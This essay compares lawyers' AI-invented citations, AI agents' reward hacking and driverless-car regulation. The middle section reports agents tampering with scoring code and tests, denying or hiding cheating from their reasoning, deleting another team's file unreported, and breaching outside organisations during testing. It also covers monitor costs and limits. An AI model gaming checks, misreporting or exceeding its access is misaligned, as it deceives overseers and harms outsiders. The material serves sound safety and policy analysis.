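Two well-known studies from 2024 found high error rates in AI answers to legal questions. One asked chatbots about federal court cases. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The other tested commercial legal research tools, which search a legal database before answering. Demir reports that these tools were wrong 17% to 33% of the time, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

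More recent work counts different kinds of error, so the rates in this table do not form a single trend.

| Systems tested | Error counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2024 | Wrong answers about federal cases | 58–88% |
| Legal research tools, 2024 | Answers with a hallucination | 17–33% |
| GPT-3.5 | Citations to a missing or different case | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | Citations to a missing or different case | 1.23% |
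| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | Citations to a missing or different case | 6.57% |
| Eight retrieval systems, August 2026 | Answers with at least one unsupported claim | 8–48% |

The three rows on citations come from Liu and colleagues, who gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They conclude that newer models do not reliably invent fewer cases. But the newest model they tested, GPT-5.1, is a year old, so their experiment cannot test Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026.

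The last row comes from *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which tested systems that retrieve legal texts before answering questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. It too used older models, the newest being GPT-5. In the best system's answers on data protection, only 1.5% of individual claims lacked support, but the answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The 20% figure matters more to a lawyer who relies on the whole answer.

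### Why lawyers still skip the check

A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case exists. According to Hicks, anyone can look up a citation for free on CourtListener, a website run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer because the lawyer has to read it. If each lookup takes two minutes and each reading takes 15, a lawyer can confirm that 30 cases exist in an hour but would need seven and a half hours to read them. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who told courts they had lacked the time to check.

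The expected fine may be lower than the cost of checking. Suppose that checking a brief costs a lawyer $600 in lost time, an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and courts notice one in five. A lawyer who skips the check has a 2% chance of a penalty. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the 158 American lawyer entries with a dollar figure, which makes the expected cost

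0.02 × $3,000 = $60.

Checking citations would pay for itself only if punishment cost the lawyer at least $30,000 in fines, lost clients and damaged reputation. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, found that plaintiffs submit filings with invented citations more often than defendants do. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so many cannot bill a client for hours spent checking.

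Many lawyers surely value their reputation at more than $30,000. But they may greatly underestimate the chance of an invented case, as people do with rare events in other decisions from experience. At GPT-4o's best error rate, a lawyer who checked 100 citations would still have a 29% chance of finding nothing wrong. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate.

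Delegation makes checking less likely, because each lawyer can assume someone else has done it. *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) describes *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which a lawyer used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline, with its invented cases, to co-counsel at another large firm. The court ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer in a Delaware case said he had received the brief at the last minute. Formal policies do not always help. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

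Some lawyers repeat the mistake while a court is watching them, which low odds of punishment cannot explain. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised a court it would not happen again and then did it again. The lawyer in the New York appeal also filed many of his fake cases after he knew about the problem. These lawyers had a strong personal reason to check, so weak incentives cannot be the whole explanation. They still explain some of the neglect, because lawyers do not bear all the harm. Opponents and court staff spend time looking for cases that don't exist, and clients can lose because of a mistake they knew nothing about.

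### Larger penalties, weak evidence of deterrence

The largest penalty in Vaquill's count is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, though that total may include the other side's legal fees. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) puts the penalty at $109,700 and calls it a possible record. The court found that someone had deleted the fake cases but left the legal claims they supposedly supported, and called this a coverup.

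Some recent penalties go beyond money. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000. But enforcement is uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted to punish him.

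Penalties grew in 2025 and early 2026 while recorded cases kept rising, and some judges wrote that lighter punishments had not worked. Penalties may still have had an effect, since there might have been even more cases without them. The later decline is consistent with both deterrence and Charlotin's explanation. If penalties caused it, cases involving lawyers should have fallen more than cases involving self-represented people, who have no licence to lose and may never hear about the fines, whereas better models would help both groups. Charlotin's database records who filed each document, so researchers could make this comparison now.

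Courts also tend to punish lawyers less if they admit the error promptly. This encourages honesty, though it slightly weakens the incentive to check beforehand. Demir reports that Texas has proposed making everyone who signs a filing state that its citations are not fabricated. Such a statement might remind people to check, but lawyers in federal court already had a duty to check when Schwartz and LoDuca ignored it.

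### Has the error rate per filing fallen?

Recorded cases of invented citations may have multiplied only because far more people use AI to write court papers. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. They also found that among federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share brought by people representing themselves had long been about 11% but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

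These estimates are uncertain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that detectors wrongly flag many non-native English speakers and miss much paraphrased AI text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the county's complaints, depending on its settings.

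The rate of recorded fake citations per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped in 2026, though subtler errors may have become more common. Recorded cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, and AI use in court papers almost certainly did not fall. The trend since 2023 is less informative because the database did not exist then. Taken at face value, Shah and Levy's figures show an 18-fold rise in AI use since 2023, while American cases involving lawyers rose 90-fold. That would mean the recorded error rate per AI-assisted filing grew about fivefold, but better recording could account for all of that increase.

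Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make courts report every AI-related sanction. This would improve the count of known cases but would not reveal how many filings nobody checked. To measure how common invented citations are, researchers would need to draw a random sample of filings each quarter, check every citation, and ask the filers whether they had used AI. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, a sample of 10,000 would put the rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

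Software could do the first pass, but people would have to review its results. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a checker built on GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. The sample should also include filings from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. The checker found more than ten in briefs filed between 2012 and 2021.

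## AI agents that cheat on their tasks

In June 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed reward hacking among five problems for researchers to solve. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. The robot could earn the reward by shutting its eyes instead of cleaning. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where he now has to deal with reward hacking in the company's products.

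Those products include AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Steven Schwartz told his judge that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. The companies that sell agents cannot claim they didn't know about reward hacking, because people in their own industry published the warning.

### A boat that never finished its race

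Six months later, Amodei and Jack Clark described a real example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game, with the game's score as the reward. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it.

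The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there instead of racing. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track. On average it still scored 20% more than human players.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a boat can finish in two minutes and hit 60 targets on the way, at 10 points each, for a total of 600. If one circle of the lagoon takes five seconds and hits three targets, two minutes of circling earns

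24 × 3 × 10 = 720 points.

The training algorithm optimizes only for points, so it makes circling more likely. The algorithm works correctly, but points are a poor measure of winning the race. Coding agents can cheat in a similar way when developers reward them for passing tests. An agent may earn the full reward by either fixing a faulty program or altering the tests.

Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game but warned that the problem was general. People often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Clark and Amodei hoped that human demonstrations, human feedback and experience from similar games would help. Developers have since used demonstrations and feedback on a huge scale, but people giving feedback reward flattery.

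Rewards still go wrong in unexpected ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, describes how an OpenAI scoring model gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models it scored learned to mention them, and newer models picked up the habit when OpenAI trained them on the earlier models' answers.

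### Cheating in tests and in everyday use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that the best models cheated on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in about 30% on another, where it could read the scoring code. The models could also tell that users would object, since they disavowed such strategies when METR's staff asked about them.

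Asking a model not to cheat may not work. In one test that MIRI describes, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and in 95% when it was told to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request did not reduce cheating.

A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to look for actions that went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule. Every model tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%, according to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The true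 rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

There is less evidence about everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. Software classified 217 of them as reward hacking and rated 121 of all the complaints as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Most of these accounts are unverified, and people seldom post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. But it does suggest that they also misbehave outside tests.

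### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model that behaves well may be doing what its developers want, or whatever it expects its grader (the automated process that scores its work) to reward. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so counting how often a model cheats does not show why it behaves well the rest of the time.

Researchers from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI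 leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

The team then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
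|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. It was far less honest when the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, the opposite of what would be expected if it followed only its developers' wishes.

The team also studied gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points. In versions that other people had trained to cheat, the average shift was 86 points. Training that rewards cheating may therefore teach a model to please its grader in general, not only to repeat one way of cheating.

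OpenAI's customers never used these versions of o3, so the results do not show how the product behaved. Most of the tests also involved coding, where graders are especially prominent. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may also recognise such an experiment as a test and choose the answer it expects the testers to want. An unsafe tendency to please graders could then help a model pass a safety evaluation.

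### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

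The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
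| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain. Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, or more if some scenarios have several variants. In 125 runs, 0.8% is one case of cheating and 4.1% is about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The order also depends on the test. In AISI's evaluation that July, all three OpenAI models tried to cheat more often than either Anthropic model.

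AISI concluded that training methods, including training meant to make models behave well, have a large effect on how often models cheat. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, so differences in ability probably don't explain most of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Luck cannot explain the gap either. Among Google's models in the table, the worst cheated nearly eight times as often as the best, which also suggests that training matters. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal with existing methods.

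Some of the low scores may understate how often the models cheat. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Cheating is also hard to detect, because human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) partly avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in coding tasks, so that a program can record whether an agent took one.

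Even a 0.8% rate would mean a lot of cheating at the scale companies use agents. In a million similar tasks, agents would cheat 8,000 times.

### Disclosure, assessors and the European Commission

In mid-2026, AI agents being tested accessed outside systems without permission and broke into several organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. These seem to be the first well-documented cases of agents harming outsiders by cheating or overreaching.

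The developers disclosed much of this themselves, which few people would have expected Apple or Google to do about the undressing apps in their stores. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic reported that one of its models had attacked three organisations. In early August, OpenAI and AISI disclosed further cases on the same day, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

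Anthropic also let outsiders examine its account of the risks, though at first on restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers cannot learn much from Anthropic's restraint in one case, because they would never have seen a review that it had blocked.

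The terms have since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but can no longer veto the reports. This makes the assessors more useful, though their access still depends on the company's permission.

Developers can argue from this record that the response is working. They look for cheating, publish what they find and use it to improve the next model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour, along with the weaknesses of each. The low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic in Gray Swan's tests support the argument. It is also supported by the source of much of the evidence against the companies, which they produced themselves or made possible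 by giving others access to their models.

But the companies tested their agents in environments that failed to contain them, and other organisations suffered as a result. Finding a fault in testing counts as a success only if the test is safe. Voluntary disclosure also lets each company decide how much to tell. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, thought OpenAI and Anthropic had not told it enough.

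Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that that office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The office had already decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

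By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

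The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk. An exemption for research makes sense while an experiment stays in the laboratory but is much harder to justify once the experiment reaches somebody else's computers. The Commission still has to apply the law as written.

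This uncertainty also makes it hard to say how long the delay was. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. That was nine years and one month after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for another year. If the research exemption covers these incidents, Europe still had no binding measure against them when they happened. However, the public had few capable agents to use before 2025, so regulators would have had little to regulate for most of those nine years.

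The Commission's first investigations also give AI developers a reason to disclose less. They target OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed their incidents and whose agents cheat least in Gray Swan's tests. Starting with them isn't improper, because the investigations concern breaches rather than cheating rates. But if companies are investigated only for what they disclose, their rivals may search less thoroughly for incidents or disclose fewer of them. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring every developer to report such incidents and by penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

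### Commercial pressure and familiar failures

Commercial pressure against fixing the problem should be weaker here than in the earlier cases. Customers may switch to a competitor if an agent alters tests instead of producing working software. AI companies also use agents in their own research, where a faked result can waste weeks. They therefore bear a larger share of the harm than an app store bears from sexual deepfakes.

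Cheating can still help sell a product, because it raises test scores. Suppose an agent honestly completes 60 of 100 tasks and cheats to pass the tests on another 10. Its maker can advertise a success rate of 70%, although one in seven of those successes is fake. As in the competition table, customers can reward the more careful firm only if they can tell which one it is. Most public data on the safety of AI models still come from the developers, according to InternetUA, so an independent comparison such as Gray Swan's could change the incentive.

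Competition also leaves less time to check models for cheating. AISI warns that faster releases may pressure outside evaluators to skip the review needed to rule it out. The concern is reasonable, but no public evidence shows that any developer noticed a serious cheating problem and released the model anyway to beat a rival.

Normalization of deviance fits part of the history. For years the best-known examples of cheating, such as a video-game boat in flames and a chatbot obsessed with goblins, were funny and hurt nobody. Later cases mostly made test scores unreliable. Højmark and colleagues note that METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. A developer that has seen many harmless cases could easily come to regard another as a routine defect.

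However, NASA's managers had persuaded themselves that the damaged seals were an acceptable risk, while AI researchers kept describing reward hacking as a danger and did not have to rediscover the 2016 warning. If familiarity with reward hacking did harm, it probably weakened precautions more than it weakened belief in the danger. Staff who expect an agent to cheat inside a test may not ask what would happen if it escaped the test by cheating.

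### An unsolved problem with partial remedies

A third explanation is that nobody knows how to stop reward hacking completely. If so, the problem persists partly because it is unsolved, and it would be unfair to judge developers as if they had refused to use a known fix.

Theory gives some support to this view. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022, calls a scoring rule hackable if some change in behaviour can raise the score while making the true result worse. The boat's points are hackable because switching from racing to circling earns more points but a worse result in the race. The paper proves that when an agent can choose any strategy, including random mixtures of strategies, almost every imperfect scoring rule is hackable. The exceptions are trivial, such as a rule that gives everything the same score.

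The reason is that an agent can shift its behaviour gradually. If the score and the true goal weigh outcomes differently, some small shift will improve one and worsen the other. But the proof shows only that such a shift exists, not that training will find it. The paper also shows that useful unhackable rules exist if the agent has only a limited set of strategies.

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues suggest that punishing bad behaviour may similarly teach a model what its grader penalises in one setting, while leaving it just as willing to please graders elsewhere.

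Cheating can also spread when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed were also more likely to cheat on a new problem; 70% did, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammate's work. A company that catches a cheat may therefore need to delete it from the team's shared records as well as reject it.

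None of this excuses a rate of 50% or 60% when other developers have reached 1% to 4%. Current methods may not be able to eliminate the last few per cent, and AISI says that training models not to cheat "may not be easy". But the much larger gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's results looks like neglect, or at least a lower priority, because competitors have already closed it.

Developers can also limit the damage from cheating that they cannot prevent. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case in the catalogue, if companies had applied it.

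Monitoring costs money, which may be why companies do not always use it. Suppose that agents complete a million tasks and cheat on 0.8% of them. A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs would produce 7,200 correct alerts and 9,920 false ones. At five minutes per alert, human review would take more than 1,400 hours, and the monitor would still miss 800 cheats. That is expensive but feasible for a large AI company. Secure test environments are also expensive, but engineers already know a lot about isolating dangerous software, and they can do it without first learning how to make a model honest.

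## Driverless cars, where regulators acted quickly

Driverless cars make their mistakes in public, on roads that governments already control, and regulators have stopped the cars within days or weeks of a serious incident. By contrast, when an AI agent cheats in a test, the company running the test often has the only record.

Some states also made rules early. When Google's self-driving project became public in October 2010, the *New York Times* was already asking what would happen if the person behind the wheel stopped paying attention. Nevada's rules requiring a licence to test such cars took effect 17 months later, in March 2012. The first reported injuries came in 2015, when a human driver ran into the back of a Google test car, and the first death came in 2018.

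### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2021. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The next day, Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. On October 24, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without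 a human driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise disputed part of this account. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors for a report that Cruise (2024) published. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Staff said they played the full video, or tried to over a poor internet connection, and expected it to "speak for itself". The firm found no proof that they meant to mislead the regulators, but it could not establish which video the DMV saw and did not interview any officials. Bryant Walker Smith noted for Stanford CIS that the report also left out GM's internal discussions.

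Cruise conceded that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, which makes the argument over the video less important. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, several cars from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May, filed a recall in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and resumed freeway driving with updated software in late July.

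The update did not solve the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on any California freeway, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will lift the restriction. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, according to the company, nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and no car had hit anything. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

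Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. On November 20 it announced two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One was over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

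### What made speed possible

Under California DMV rules, a company needs a permit from the department before it can offer driverless rides on public roads. Inside Global Tech explains that the company must satisfy officials that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and that officials can withdraw the permit if they later find such a risk or an imminent hazard. Officials don't need a new law or a court's permission to do this. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime. By contrast, an appeals court put Minnesota's ban on undressing tools on hold while xAI challenged it.

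Regulators also learn about crashes because companies must report them. On June 29, 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). They had to report the more serious crashes within 24 hours. A company can leave facts out of a report, as Cruise did, but it then risks punishment for the omission as well as the crash.

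Finally, it is easy to tell who is responsible. One company runs each fleet, and its name is on the cars. Crashes happen in front of witnesses, and the cars' own cameras record them. This evidence allowed investigators to separate the harm done by the Cruise car from the harm done by the driver who fled.

The technologies in three earlier cases lacked most of these conditions when their harms emerged.

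| Technology | Permit a regulator could suspend | Mandatory incident reports | Known operator | Harm easy to see and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Police face searches | No | No | Yes, but defendants often did not know of the search | The arrest, but often not the search |
| Chatbots | No | No | Yes | No, because conversations are private and causes disputed |
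| Image generators | No | No | Sometimes | The image, but often not its maker |

Grok helps to show that the most important condition for quick action is a regulator that already has the power to intervene. Everyone knew that xAI ran Grok, and Grok posted its pictures publicly under its own name. But xAI had not needed a permit to launch it, so no American agency had one to suspend. The fastest action against a chatbot, Italy's order against Replika, came from a data protection authority that could already stop a company from processing people's data.

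### The death in Tempe

Driverless cars were not always well regulated. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco, with people behind the wheel but without the permit that California required. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations a week later. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and the state required no such permit.

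On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the operator had been looking at a phone. The investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

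Arizona had light rules, but Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The federal order requiring companies to report crashes came three years and three months after her death. A permit requirement like California's might not have saved her, because California had given Uber a permit in March 2017. Permits make it easier to stop a company, but officials still have to recognise the danger in time.

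### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (about 182 instead of 1,023), regardless of who was at fault. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95% (about 3 instead of 58).

Waymo's own researchers made this comparison. They took the company's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and calculated human crash rates from police records and mileage in the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. They published the method in peer-reviewed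 papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and anyone can download the data.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. This let them compare Waymo's crashes with those in police records without estimating how many crashes people don't report.

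| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The rates differ because Waymo counted every alleged injury and IIHS did not, but the reductions are almost the same. The IIHS figure is based on only 14 injury crashes. Teoh and his co-authors did not know whether anyone was hurt in another seven, but if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate would still be about 72% below the human rate. For crashes of all severities, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

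Some of the benefit comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Neither analysis can show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, too few to measure a reduction accurately. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. No other company publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, and federal rules don't require them to. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warns that the data are not good enough to monitor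 a large expansion.

### Dread, precaution or existing power

Regulators therefore moved fastest against a technology whose leading operator has a much better injury record than human drivers. Public dread is one possible reason. Driverless cars are new, their passengers can't control them, and videos of them driving badly spread quickly. Teoh and colleagues think the Tempe and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence enough to shut down both companies' programmes. A human driver started the Cruise crash, but the driverless car got most of the attention.

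Dread explains the regulators' own decisions less well. In August 2023, two months before the crash, a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, authorised Cruise and Waymo to expand in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before allowing the expansion, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). In August 2026 the commission approved a larger service area for Waymo (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Three months later the DMV barred Waymo only from freeways. Officials acting mainly out of fear would probably have taken the cars off city streets too.

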